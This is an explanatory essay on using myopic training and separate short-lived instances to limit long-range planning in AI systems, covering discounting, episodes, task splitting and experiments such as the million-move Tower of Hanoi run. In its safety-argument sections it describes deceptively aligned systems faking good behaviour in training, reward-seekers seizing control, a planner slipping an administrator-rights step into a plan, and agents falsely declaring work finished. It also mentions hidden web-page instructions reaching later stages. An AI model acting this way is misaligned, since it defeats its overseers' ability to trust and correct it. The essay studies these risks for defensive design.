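# Myopia in AI systems: using short-horizon training and separate instances to limit long-term planning

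## What it means for an AI system to be myopic

In AI safety research, a myopic system is one whose choices depend only on what happens soon, such as the reward for its next step. In most of machine learning, myopia, or short-sightedness, is considered a fault. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a study of agents that run on large language models, uses "myopic traps" to measure the harm it does. These are first moves that score near the top when a program judges them one step at a time, but that put the right answer out of reach or make the path to it much longer.

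Some alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, want systems to be myopic. A system that ignores the distant future has little reason to plan for it, and so, they hope, little reason to plan against the people in charge of it. For long tasks, they propose dividing the work into short stages, training or running each stage separately, and passing only a small amount of material that people can inspect from one stage to the next. How much safer this makes a system depends on the kind of myopia it has, because people use the word for several different things.

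### Reward, return and discounting

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system takes an action, receives a number called a reward, finds itself in a new situation and acts again. Each round is called a step. For a chess program, a step is a move. For a language model, developers may define a step as a single token (a word or a piece of one), a whole message, or a call to an outside tool such as a search engine. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

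"Led to" hides a decision, though. A chess move may earn nothing when the program plays it and win the game thirty moves later. The usual algorithms therefore credit an action with its return, which is the sum of the present reward and the future ones, with later rewards counting for less. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from an AI safety organisation, writes the return at step t as

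Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on.

Suppose a system must choose between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards. Action B gives 0 now and 3 at the next step. At a discount factor of 0, A has a return of 1 and B has a return of 0, so the system chooses A. At a discount factor of 0.9, A still has a return of 1, but B has a return of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the system chooses B. B has the higher return whenever the discount factor is above one third.

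The horizon is how far ahead results still influence what a system learns to do in training, or what it chooses to do. With a discount factor of 0, the training horizon is a single step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the influence of later rewards fades gradually. A reward twenty steps away has about 12% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward fifty steps away has about 0.5%.

Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger's *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) describes agents with "a time discount rate of zero", and other forum posts use similar wording. The phrase here means a discount factor of 0, so only the present counts. In economics, a discount rate of zero means the opposite, that the future counts as much as the present.

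Whatever the discount factor, the return only includes rewards within an episode, which is the set of actions whose training signals depend on shared rewards. A game of chess is a standard example. Redwood Research describes the standard practice for language models as giving a single reward at the end of the episode, so every action has the same return. The opening sentence of a long piece of work gets full credit for how the work turned out, so this kind of training is far from myopic. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, finds that training is moving toward denser credit for individual steps as tasks lengthen. Denser credit alone doesn't make training myopic, because if the algorithm still adds the step rewards together, step 5 gets credit for what happens at step 50.

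An episode also doesn't always match a single transcript. Developers sometimes train a model to review its own work and confess to any cheating, and they reward the confession separately from the work. The transcript then contains two episodes, even though it reads as one conversation. Several transcripts can also belong to a single episode if they jointly determine one reward.

### Four things that can be short

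"Short-horizon" can refer to the horizon of a system's training, the length of a run, the memory that survives from one run to the next, or the scope of what the system cares about, meaning the results its choices aim at, whether or not it has feelings. An instance is one run of a model with its own context, which is the text available to it during that run. A developer may run thousands of instances of a model at once, all with the same weights (the numbers adjusted by training).

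An AI system can be trained with a short horizon even when its runs are long. For example, a coding agent might work on one program for 500 steps, while training rewards each step on its own and passes no credit back from later steps. *MONA* (2025), a method from Google DeepMind, trains in roughly this way and relies on the reward for each step to account for later effects.

The reverse, a short run with incentives that extend past its end, is easier to build by accident. Suppose a developer has fifty instances write one function each, ends each run after a few minutes, and then rewards all fifty according to whether the assembled program works. Training credits each instance with a result that arrives after that instance has ended, and by Redwood's definition the fifty runs form one episode. Splitting the work into short runs therefore doesn't change how far ahead the incentives reach.

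How much a system remembers is separate from both its training horizon and its scope of concern. *The Horizon Gap* divides an agent's memory into three tiers: context, external storage and weights. Starting each instance with an empty context clears only the first. An instance may still find a file that an earlier one left behind, and even without files, the instances share weights and therefore whatever aims training put there. A system that retains nothing from yesterday's run may thus still have a long scope of concern and act to bring about something next year. Similarly, a customer-service system that can read ten years of correspondence has a short training horizon if it learns only from the customer's rating of each single reply.

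Scope is the hardest of the four to observe. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) divides reward-seekers, systems that want reward for its own sake, into those that want reward only on the current episode and those that want it for some larger "self", such as every model with the same weights. Redwood Research describes an even narrower scope, in which the system chooses each action only for that action's return, regardless of the returns of other actions in the episode. Such a system could run for a week with a scope of one action. If all its training used a single reward at the end of each episode, every action in an episode would have the same return, so in ordinary use the system would behave just like one that wants reward on the whole episode.

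### Myopic training and myopic cognition

Myopic training is a procedure that reinforces an action only by its immediate or near-term reward, and one can mostly establish whether training is myopic by reading the code. A trained system has myopic cognition if it does not choose actions for their later effects. Xu and Hubinger use "myopia" to mean the cognition. They say that myopic training might produce it but is not sufficient, and that in 2021 it was unclear exactly what myopic cognition is.

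Training a model over a short horizon does not guarantee that its goals will be short-term. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as it can within ten minutes. The model might learn to maximise gold coins over the next ten minutes, or it might learn to maximise them over all time. If both goals earn the same reward within the ten minutes, something other than the reward determines which one training produces. Perhaps the all-time goal is simpler, and training favours simple goals. The all-time goal might even persist if it earned slightly less reward, because training does not remove every small inefficiency. Carlsmith offers humans as a rough precedent, since some people care about consequences a trillion years away even though natural selection has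 never responded to consequences that distant.

A system with long-term aims could work out that training rewards short-sighted behaviour, and behave that way until training ends. Abram Demski raised this possibility early, in *Partial Agency* (2019), suggesting that a system that pursues goals of its own might respond myopically on the training examples while holding less myopic values. A test that only measures behaviour in training cannot distinguish such a system from a truly myopic one.

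Myopic training still has some effect, and Demski gives a good account of the mechanism for the simple case of a network that learns to answer one question at a time. Suppose the network could give a slightly worse answer now that makes a later question much easier. Training credits the benefit to whichever parts of the network answered the later question, whether or not they helped make it easier. The parts that made the earlier answer worse are penalized, so over time the network comes to be dominated by parts that don't make this trade. Demski himself points out a gap in this argument. If the same parts both worsen the earlier answer and exploit the result, the behaviour can sustain itself, and a network that has come to plan toward a goal may be unified in exactly this way.

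Estimates of how often training on short episodes would produce a system with longer-term concerns currently rest on judgement. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* gives tentative odds for near-future systems, assuming they seek reward of some kind. It puts 55% on systems that want reward only on the current episode, 25% on systems that want reward beyond the episode and act to protect that aim from training, and 20% on systems that want it but do nothing to protect it. One reason the last two add up to as much as 45% is that the texts models learn from tend to refer to an AI by its model name, as a single thing, so the "self" whose reward matters may start out larger than one instance. The figures are not measurements of any actual model, but a developer who accepted them would consider short scope only slightly more likely than not.

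### What "the episode is short" can mean

Even the claim about training depends on what counts as an episode, and Carlsmith distinguishes two concepts. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit of time that the developers have decided to call an episode and at the end of which they give reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the span over which training directly pressures the system to care about results. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be far shorter than six months but cannot be longer, because no update during training could have responded to anything after 1 July. The two spans often coincide, but someone has to check whether they do in a given case.

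Carlsmith's main example is a small game in which, each day, an agent either takes 1 unit of reward for itself or gives 10 units to the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode. David Krueger and colleagues tried this with simple agents in 2020 and found that whether training made them generous depended on the algorithm. Plain policy-gradient training, which strengthens actions in proportion to their return, taught the agents to take the 1 unit, so the incentivized episode was in fact one day. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action has brought, sometimes taught them to give. In the results Carlsmith reproduces, three agents learned to take and two learned to give almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm ignored reward from later days. The likely explanation is that an agent that gave yesterday receives 10 units today, and if it gives again,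 the running estimate counts those 10 units as reward for giving.

Language models learn by predicting the next token, but on Carlsmith's understanding of the standard architecture, an episode is longer than a single prediction, because training also rewards the computation at one position for helping with predictions at later positions. Developers can also create pressure to optimise over a longer period when they choose which trained models to keep. If they train a thousand game-playing agents for a hundred games each and keep whichever does best in the last game, they favour any agent that found a way to sacrifice early games for that one. Carlsmith expects this kind of pressure to be much weaker than the pressure from training itself.

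Suppose a company rewards a model today for actions that look likely to raise the company's profits over ten years. By Carlsmith's definition, the incentivized episode is short, because it includes only results that actually occur and then influence a training update, and the actual profits from year ten never affect training. But if the judges are good enough, the model that earns the most reward may be one that really pursues long-term profit. Carlsmith argues in the same report that short episodes used for this purpose make goals that extend past the episode more likely, just as long episodes do. This argument is relevant to approval-directed agents, which choose the actions that an overseer would rate highly.

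When a developer says that the episode is short, it helps to ask which later events could still change the update for a given action, and whether the reward includes anyone's forecast of later events that could not change it.

### The basic safety argument

Reinforcement learning researchers had long called an agent with a discount factor of 0 myopic. The term entered alignment work around 2019, largely through forum posts. That year, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, by Michael Cohen and colleagues, presented Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, a learning algorithm and a specification of the physical surroundings of the computer that runs it. In August 2019, Evan Hubinger described a myopic agent in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* as one that considers only how best to answer the current question. Demski took up "Evan's notion of myopia"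 the following month. By July 2020 the forum LessWrong had a topic page for the idea, and in 2021 Xu and Hubinger listed its remaining problems.

Hubinger's post gives the main safety argument for myopia, which is that it removes the motive for deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned system has unwanted aims but behaves well during training so that it can act on those aims later. This only makes sense if the system values what it would gain later, and a myopic agent gives that gain no weight when it chooses.

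Xu and Hubinger turn this into a toy problem with one button. An agent that presses it gets 1 unit of reward in this episode and loses 10 in the next. Not pressing represents deception, since it gives up reward now to do better later, and they want an agent that reliably presses. If an agent values the next episode at γ times the present one, pressing is worth 1 − 10γ, so it presses whenever γ is below one tenth. Seeking power usually involves the same trade-off, because gathering money, computing capacity or access to other machines takes effort and risks discovery, and most of the benefit comes afterwards.

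This gives a system less reason for such behaviour but does not by itself make it safe, because a system indifferent to the future could still have harmful goals in the present. Xu and Hubinger observe that an agent could myopically pursue the goal of never pressing the button, though they doubt that anything like this matters much in practice. They also worry that instances with no concern for the future might still strike the equivalent of a deal with one another. In a comment under Hubinger's post, Demski asked how short a horizon would be short enough. He imagined a system with a horizon of one second that would consume all the world's resources in the first half second if this helped it in the second half.

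Today's systems are nowhere near that fast, and for them the size of the episode probably matters more. Redwood Research points out that a reward-seeker that expects its reward after one modest task has little opportunity to seize control of anything before then, whereas one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode might find that seizing control is the best way to get a high score. Redwood Research's later essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) says that systems that want only things like the reward for their current actions are easier to defend against than long-term schemers. It also predicts that they will pose an "enormous" risk of loss of control once they are far more capable than people.

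The other early objection was that myopia could make a system less capable. Alex Turner, replying to Hubinger, thought that myopia had "the wrong shape". He argued that deception is worthwhile because of the power a system accumulates, so penalising gains in power directly might sacrifice less of the system's ability. Hubinger answered that the loss depends on the task. He conceded that short-sightedness might be a big handicap where a system has to learn what people value, but not for a model that learns to imitate a person who can consult the model. A far-sighted version might give that person a blank answer, because a person without help is easier to predict next time. A short-sighted version is more useful because it only tries to match the person's answer to the current question.

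## Deciding whether a task can be split into short stages

Hubinger's answer to Turner, that the loss of ability depends on the task, applies to splitting as well. Some long jobs divide into stages with almost no loss, while others stop working once nobody can see the whole. A developer can get a fair idea of which kind a job is by asking four questions before building anything:

- Can someone write down the state of the work briefly, so that a newcomer could carry on from the note alone?
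- Can someone judge each stage's product on delivery, without waiting to see how the whole job turns out?
- Will a mistake come to light before later stages build on it?
- Does an overall plan already exist, or can someone make one separately?

A task is a good candidate for splitting into short stages when its state is easy to write down. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Three short lists describe the position completely, however many moves have gone by. Mediation between two business partners is a bad candidate, because on day five a good mediator relies on hesitations and half-offers from earlier days that nobody thought to note down. *The Horizon Gap* treats the length of a task and the amount of text a model can attend to as independent, since the software around a model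 can summarise a long task as it goes so that it fits in a short context, at some risk to correctness. The risk is greatest when nobody knows yet which details will matter. A quick way to test whether a summary keeps enough detail is to stop a job halfway, give the summary to a fresh instance, and compare its next action with that of an instance that has the full history.

Translating a program into another language one function at a time is easy to judge at each stage, because each new function can be tested against the old one. Choosing a research direction is hard to judge, since the evidence may take years to arrive. Having a second model do the judging may not help. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Models designed new evaluations, none of which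 METR's staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automatic tests can mislead too. *The Horizon Gap* attributes a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, to weak tests or leaked training data. An overseer's approval can replace a test, though relying on it may reduce performance somewhat.

A stage's output can also look fine when it is delivered and cause problems later. In bookkeeping, the books must match the bank statement every month, so a mistyped amount rarely survives into the next. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a database example with no such check. An agent builds a table early on and fails to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table, so the totals come out too high, but checking only the later analyses would find nothing wrong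 because each is correct given its input. In another of the paper's examples, an agent deletes a backup before the data has finished copying, and catching the mistake afterwards doesn't help. Asking a model to review its own work is a weak safeguard, because models don't reliably improve their reasoning that way without outside information.

Moving 400 product pages to a new website template takes very little planning once someone has done the first few. With a hard maths problem, what to try next depends on what the last attempt turned up, so nobody can list the stages in advance. Sometimes a person or a separate instance can write the plan as its own stage and revise it now and then. But the planner has to think about the whole job, so this stage still has a long horizon and needs closer monitoring than the others.

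If a task fails one of these criteria, it may still be possible to split part of it. For example, a team could leave the choice of research question to people and split the literature search into short stages.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose every step of a job must be right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. Then the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. A system that gets 99.9% of steps right would look excellent on most tests, but its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 37%. Over 10,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 22,000.

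Splitting a task can make it less likely to fail because an instance with a short, clean context may make fewer errors, and because short outputs are easy to check or redo. Without these benefits, a thousand instances that each take one step fail as often as one instance that takes a thousand steps, if the chance of error at each step is the same.

One way to check a step without a judge is to run several instances on it and use the answer that most of them give. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a version that keeps sampling answers until one leads every other by k votes. They calculated its reliability by assuming the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer.

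Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every vote. The result is a sequence in which the rival wins. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every such pair, so these are also the overall odds that the right answer wins, and the probability of getting the step right is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

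With p = 0.99, a single vote has odds of 99 to 1 of being right. Requiring a lead of k = 3 votes raises the odds to about 970,000 to 1, and k = 4 raises them to about 96 million to 1. A job of 1,048,575 steps therefore succeeds about 34% of the time at k = 3 and 99% of the time at k = 4. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer job needs only slightly more voting. If p is below one half, voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win, and a larger required lead increases that likelihood further.

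### A million moves without an error

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In 2025, language models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks (six take 63 moves) but failed almost every time with more.

Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate instance of gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model. Each instance received the rules, the previous move and the current position. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next instance. For each move, an answer won when it led by three votes. The software also threw away any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both were signs of confusion. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. The system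 got all 1,048,575 moves right.

However, the instances didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle, because every prompt contained the strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the instance was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. With an even number of disks, anyone who follows this rule will solve the puzzle without looking ahead. Cognizant (2025), the company whose laboratory ran the experiment, likewise describes the instances as sharing one global strategy.

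So all the planning took place before the first instance ran. The researchers acknowledge this, explaining that they wanted to measure execution separately from what they call "insights". They also note that models usually suggest the same strategy when nobody supplies one. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that short stages can carry out a very long plan that is already known, but very little evidence that they can find one. It also tested only short runs, since the researchers used an ordinary model and did not retrain it with a short horizon.

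Before the full run, they tried several models on a sample of moves and projected what each would cost for a 95% chance of a perfect solution. Some of the projections by Meyerson and colleagues were:

| Model | Errors per move | Lead required (k) | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
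| haiku-4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |

The most accurate model on the list would have cost nearly three times as much as gpt-4.1-mini. Gpt-4.1-nano charges a quarter as much per token as gpt-4.1-mini but makes so many errors that it would have cost twelve times as much overall. (A short conventional program solves the puzzle for practically nothing, as the researchers acknowledge, but they chose it as a test of reliability.)

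This kind of voting works best with very small stages, because two answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly, and two instances that each make 1,000 moves will seldom produce identical lists. On the paper's cost formula, with p = 0.99 per move, stages of 100 moves would cost about twice as much as single-move stages for the same reliability, and stages of 1,000 moves would cost about 17,000 times as much. Even short written reports are hard to vote on, because two good paragraphs almost never match word for word. The researchers suggest having a model decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which brings back the need for a judge.

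The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and in this experiment they nearly were. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting to settle. In the wrong answers the paper reproduces, the model read one peg's list from the wrong end and mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. If a model makes the same mistake on an input more than half the time, the mistake wins the vote, and more voting doesn't help.

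Giving each instance only the current position has a further weakness. *LEAD* (2026), a later paper on the same puzzle, explains that discarding the history stops old errors in the context from piling up. However, an instance that receives a wrong but legal-looking position then has no earlier record to compare it against.

Meyerson and colleagues let instances make the plan in a smaller experiment on multiplication. Some instances proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces. With enough voting, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is a start, but school textbooks explain how to break up a long multiplication, so it is a weak test of planning.

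### Ten minutes each

In 2018, the research organisation Ought tested with human volunteers whether complex thinking can be broken into small parts that each make sense on their own, an idea known as factored cognition. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes how 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles need both a mathematical idea and a working program. Each person had ten minutes with the shared notes and code, then passed them to someone who had not seen any of the previous work. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, after 48 hours of work in total.

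Relay probably works better than the solve rate suggests. Forty-eight hours over 40 problems averages 72 minutes, or about seven turns, per problem, and only 25 had more than five people in the chain. On one unsolved problem, the answer was off by 0.00000001. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is "probably" less efficient for inexperienced players, since they didn't run a rigorous comparison with people working alone.

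The individual failures are more useful than the average. In the longest chain, which had 41 people, one wrong line of code survived to the last person. The program was too large for anyone to easily understand it and find the bug in ten minutes, and Project Euler only checks the final answer, so the players got no warning of the mistake along the way. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes needing the whole turn to read it. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had already done the planning and left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

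Only some of this applies to AI. A language model can read ten pages in seconds, so catching up takes much less time. The bug that 41 people missed is harder to dismiss. It got through because there was no check between stages, and a model that trusts the code it inherits will also pass on such a bug, however fast it reads.

### What goes wrong as tasks get longer

Systems that aren't split into stages also struggle with longer tasks, and what splitting could fix depends on why they struggle. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called HORIZON from more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by adding subtasks, and collected over 3,100 trajectories (records of what an agent did) from 2025 models in OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 families. As the number of subtasks grew, success stayed fairly steady or declined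 gently at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for websites and later for databases and operating systems.

If every step has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, which falls most at the start. A success rate that stays high as subtasks are added and then drops therefore suggests that errors become more likely as a run goes on, which is a reason to prefer short runs. This inference is loose, because adding a subtask doesn't always add the same number of steps.

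An AI judge then sorted the failures into seven categories. Its labels closely matched a person's when the researchers compared them on 40 failed runs. About 72.5% of failures arose during the work, from causes such as misread instructions, bad plans, unnoticed changes in the environment and errors carried forward. The other 27.5% came from limited memory, forgotten instructions and false assumptions. Planning and memory failures became more prominent as tasks grew.

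Splitting a task into stages should help when an agent forgets instructions. In one example from the study, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments part of a database, and a later cleanup step proposes deleting an index there, although the instruction is still in the agent's context. A handoff (the material one stage passes to the next) can repeat that rule to every instance. I don't see a similar remedy for bad plans. They tend to come early and spoil the later steps, and a stage that correctly carries out its part of a bad plan adds to the damage. The models in the study are more than a year old, so the task lengths at which they failed are out of date, and the mix of causes may have changed too.

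### Where the planning goes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, raised a theoretical objection in a discussion of one of Hubinger's proposals. As other participants reconstructed his view, a plan that brings about chosen results far in the future must come from reasoning about the far future. So if a collection of myopic parts produces such a plan, either the parts weren't myopic or together they reason about the far future.

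Hubinger agreed that the most important problems need long-range planning, but he argued that a myopic system could still solve them by working out how some other process would answer each question. His example was HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Running HCH directly would be impractical, so one would train a model to imitate it. The people in HCH could deliberate about the next fifty years, while the model's only objective would be to get the current answer right.

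Critics replied that a model that imitates the deliberation well enough to be useful will also reproduce whatever is dangerous in it, including any deception, while a model that imitates it badly won't be capable enough. Hubinger answered that one should choose a process that isn't deceptive, and that the myopia is there to stop the imitator from adding deception of its own. He conceded that HCH is probably not capable enough and that one would need stronger objectives. Yudkowsky also objected that accurate imitations would arrive too late and that inaccurate ones would be deadly at scale. Hubinger accepted this as an objection to plain imitation, because a model's resemblance to the person it copies doesn't guarantee anything about its aims, but he thought a better theory could specify safe imitators.

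Hubinger was not proposing an assembly of short stages, so the exchange doesn't settle whether one would be safe. It does give developers a good question to ask about any design: where does the thinking about distant results take place? In the million-move experiment, people put that thinking in the prompt, in two sentences that anyone can read. When a manager approves each stage, the manager does part of it. If nobody can identify where it happens and the system still handles new long-range problems well, the model is probably doing the planning despite the short stages.

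### Competing with systems that nobody splits

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman are more optimistic about leaving the long-range part to people. They argue that the world is too unpredictable for extra computing power to improve long-range foresight much, so AI's advantage over people should be greatest on short tasks. People who set the strategy and hand the short tasks to AI could then keep up with an AI that plans for itself. A common reply in forum debates is that real jobs are hard to split this way. Running an online service takes knowledge of code, servers and users at once, so companies often give such work to a single employee. Those who prefer separate modules accept some loss of performance where the modules connect because people can train, test and monitor each one separately.

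How much of that loss developers will accept depends on how good unsplit systems are, and those systems are improving fast. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. (This is different from the training horizon, so a model trained on one step at a time could in principle have a time horizon of a week.) According to Newsroom America, METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, or increasing eightfold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended the tests to far longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

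At that pace, a developer who splits a job only because no model can do it in one go may no longer need to within months. But a time horizon is the length of task that a model completes only half the time. If failures came at a constant rate, a model with a 50% chance of completing a 24-hour task would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 20 minutes or less. Anyone who needs reliable work still has a reason to check it at short intervals, whatever they think about myopia.

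The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a much stronger criticism. He compares extrapolations from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about AI on their own internal work. The extrapolation for September 2026 is 26.7 hours at 80% success, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, or about 12 minutes and 9 minutes respectively. If he is right, a lot of real work still has to be split into short pieces, and Barak and Edelman's division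 of labour is closer to how companies already use these systems than METR's curve suggests.

Much of the gap between the two pictures is probably because some work is easier to check. Reinforcement learning has brought the quickest gains in coding and maths, where a program can verify the answer, and Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at work that takes judgement. Tasks with checkable answers are also the easiest to split, so a developer who splits them will face the strongest competition from unsplit systems. The competition is weaker in work that takes judgement, but it's also much harder to tell whether a stage has succeeded.

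## Cutting the task and fixing what passes between stages

A developer whose task splits well still has to decide where to divide it, who divides it, how much information each stage is given about the overall goal, and what one stage may pass to the next. Most of the teams that have published such systems wanted better results or lower computing costs rather than myopia, but their experience shows the drawbacks of each decision and where long-range planning can carry over from one stage to the next.

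### Where to cut

The best place to divide a task is usually where a piece of work is complete and someone can check it. Anthropic learned this from coding agents that build web applications over many sessions, each starting with an empty context, as it describes in *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025). When an agent got only a general request, such as to build a clone of the company's chat website, it tried to build everything at once and often ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened from half-finished, undocumented code, and it spent a lot of time getting the basic application to work again. Anthropic then told the agent to make limited progress in each session, feature by feature, and to leave code that a developer could extend without tidying it first.

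Another option is to cut the task at a fixed length. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, stop a model after a few thousand tokens of reasoning, even in the middle of a calculation, and restart it with the last part of the text. Nobody has to judge where a piece of work ends, but the text passed on is unfinished reasoning, which is much harder to check than a finished feature.

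Smaller stages aren't always better. Every cut adds a handoff, which takes time, may lose a detail, and gives an earlier instance another opportunity to influence a later one. A cut is most likely to be worthwhile where a check takes place or just before an irreversible action, such as deleting a backup.

### Who makes the cut

If people divide the task themselves, they also do the long-range planning. This is slow, but for work that repeats they only have to do it once. A company that processes invoices can set up a fixed pipeline where one stage extracts the figures, another matches them to an order and another drafts the payment. The pipeline can't adapt to a job its designers didn't foresee, but no model has to plan the whole process.

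For more varied work, a model can make the plan. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for everyday requests, such as researching a subject and then revising a slide deck. A language model divides each request into one to six subtasks, then carries them out in order. In a test on 104 requests, most plans had two to four subtasks, and 16 had only one.

The planning model then plans over a long horizon, even if it runs for only a minute. If it had an unwanted aim, the later stages could advance that aim without sharing it. Suppose a planner includes "give the maintenance account administrator rights" among 40 sensible steps. An instance that optimizes only for completing its own step will carry it out. But most of the long-range thinking is now in one document, which a person can read before any work starts.

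It is harder to decide how detailed the plan should be. In March 2026, Anthropic described a newer coding system in which a planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Its developer told the planner to avoid detailed technical design, because a mistake there would carry through into everything built on it. A loose plan limits the damage from such mistakes, but it leaves more decisions to the later stages, so a person who approves the plan has approved less of what the system will do.

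### How much each stage knows about the goal

OneDayAgent gives every subtask the user's whole request, with an instruction to treat it as reference and complete only the current subtask. It does this so that early requirements, such as a document's format, don't get lost in later subtasks.

If an instance knows the final goal, only its instructions keep it to its own piece of the work, which is a weak way to enforce myopia. It can still choose actions that serve the final goal and guess what later stages will do. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, recommends controlling the information that passes between components. A component can't perform a task that depends on information it lacks, and it can't pass that information on, however the components encode their messages.

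A compromise is to pass on the constraints without the purpose. The stage that edits the slides needs to be told that they must be in French and have at most ten lines each, but not that they are for a takeover bid. Someone has to work out which requirements each stage needs, and a stage can't recover one that this person missed. A capable model may also infer the purpose from the slides, so withholding it works best when the material reveals little about it.

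### What form the handoff takes

Anthropic's session-based coding agents use free text, a fixed form and a product together. The free text is a progress file where each session records what it did. The form is a list of features, more than 200 for the chat website, each with a description, steps for checking it and a field that records whether it passes. The opening session marks every feature as failing. This also dealt with the problem of instances arriving late in a project, seeing how much already existed and declaring the job finished. The product is the code, with a history of every change.

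Free text is the hardest to control because it can carry anything, including details that nobody thought to put on a form. A form is easy to inspect but loses whatever it has no field for. Tests can show that a product does what it should, but they reveal little about what else is in it. For example, a program can pass every test and still contain a function that nobody asked for or a message in a comment.

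The interface is the rule that sets what a handoff may contain and in what form, and it restricts handoffs only if software enforces it. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference website, Anthropic's team kept the feature list in JSON, a structured data format, because models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a formatted text file. Models could still overwrite the JSON file. JR Academy, a training company, recommends an immutable feature list in its guide to such systems. A stricter developer would have a separate program run the tests and record the results, so that no session could write to the list.

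In OneDayAgent, each subtask officially passes on only a brief answer and its result files, and the software discards the full trace of reasoning and tool use. But the subtasks share a workspace, so a later one may be able to open other files that an earlier one left there. In practice, the handoff includes everything the next stage can read. Summaries can also carry unwanted content. Zheng and colleagues warn that if hidden instructions in a web page survive when the software compresses the context, they may reach later subtasks and even the final check.

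### What the cuts add in practice

Zheng and colleagues measured the value of splitting by switching off parts of their system. They compared four versions on the same 104 requests, with a language model as the judge:

| Version of OneDayAgent | Score (0 to 1) | Minutes per task | Tasks that scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting, no final check | 0.771 | 27.6 | 9 |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 3 |
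| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 5 |

Adding a final check to undivided work improved the score as much as splitting the work did, and added only a fifth as much time. The undivided, unchecked version also beat the full system on 12 tasks. With so few tasks, differences of two or three points could partly be chance, but based on these results, someone who cared only about quality would add the check first. The main reason to split this kind of work therefore has to be safety.

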